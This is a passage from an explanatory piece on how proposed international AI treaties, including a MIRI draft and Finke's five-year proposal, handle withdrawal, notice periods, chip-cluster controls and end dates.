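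A state that withdrew from an AI treaty could resume training while the others were still waiting out the grace period. Drafters can avoid this by running the grace period during the state's notice period, when the limits still bind it. The parties would meet as soon as a government gave notice. If they failed to replace its share of output and population or agree on new terms, the limits would end for all of them on the day it left.

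### Notice, disarmament and an end date

The MIRI draft makes withdrawal much harder. It has unlimited duration, and a party may leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either put its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains exposed to the measures, including force, that the draft allows against any state close to superintelligence.

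The researchers want these barriers because one country's exit to build superintelligence could lead others to follow. MIRI's *Summary* also presents orderly withdrawal as one way to avert military conflict. The commentary suggests stronger measures for parties that want them. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working.

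Critics doubt that a superpower would permanently give up control of its AI infrastructure. Under these rules, an American president who wanted to leave would first have to disable the country's large chip clusters or hand them over while China watched. Supporters reply that leaders who already feared superintelligence would see the choice differently, because members would have chips to run existing models, while a state outside would have neither chips nor safety from the coalition. This reply holds only while those leaders stay in office. Finke argues that an agreement that preserves too little sovereignty makes violations more likely, and a government that can't leave openly may well cheat.

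Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would spend that time working out when governments could safely relax the limits, and the parties would then have to accept its conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw in response to extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a party that gave notice on the first day of construction would be free of the treaty at about the time the outsider finished. Twelve months' notice could leave it eight months behind. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing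 frontier AI. The recommendation assumes that China and all NATO members have joined and that they can't switch off one another's chips.

Four months is very little time for the remaining parties to hold a conference and either persuade other states to ratify or prepare to resume training. A legislature may need longer than that for a single vote. A compromise would be a longer notice period that the parties could shorten if inspectors or intelligence services confirmed that an outsider was building.

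None of the earlier treaties Finke examined has criteria for ending once its purpose is achieved. Such criteria are especially hard to write for AI. If the test were a period without serious accidents, someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident, and a safe period under the limits would be weak evidence of what would happen without them. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough, but governments might disagree with it about how to weigh mass unemployment against human extinction. The MIRI researchers suggest that the conditions might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

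A fixed end date also creates a rush like the one before the agreement takes effect. Finke notes that developers who were confident governments wouldn't renew the agreement could spend its last years preparing. They could buy chips and build data centres without breaking a limit on training, then start training the day after the agreement expired. Monitoring or limiting construction would reduce this problem but give inspectors more work.

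Drafters could combine the five-year term with the coverage tests. Toward the end of each term, every party would decide whether to renew, and the limits would continue only if the renewing states again passed 75% of output and 65% of population. No party could end the treaty for the others mid-term, and each government would know at signing how long it might remain bound after a rival lost interest. But the United States would regain its veto at every renewal if it still had more than a quarter of world output, and every five years Nigeria could ask for something in return for its signature.
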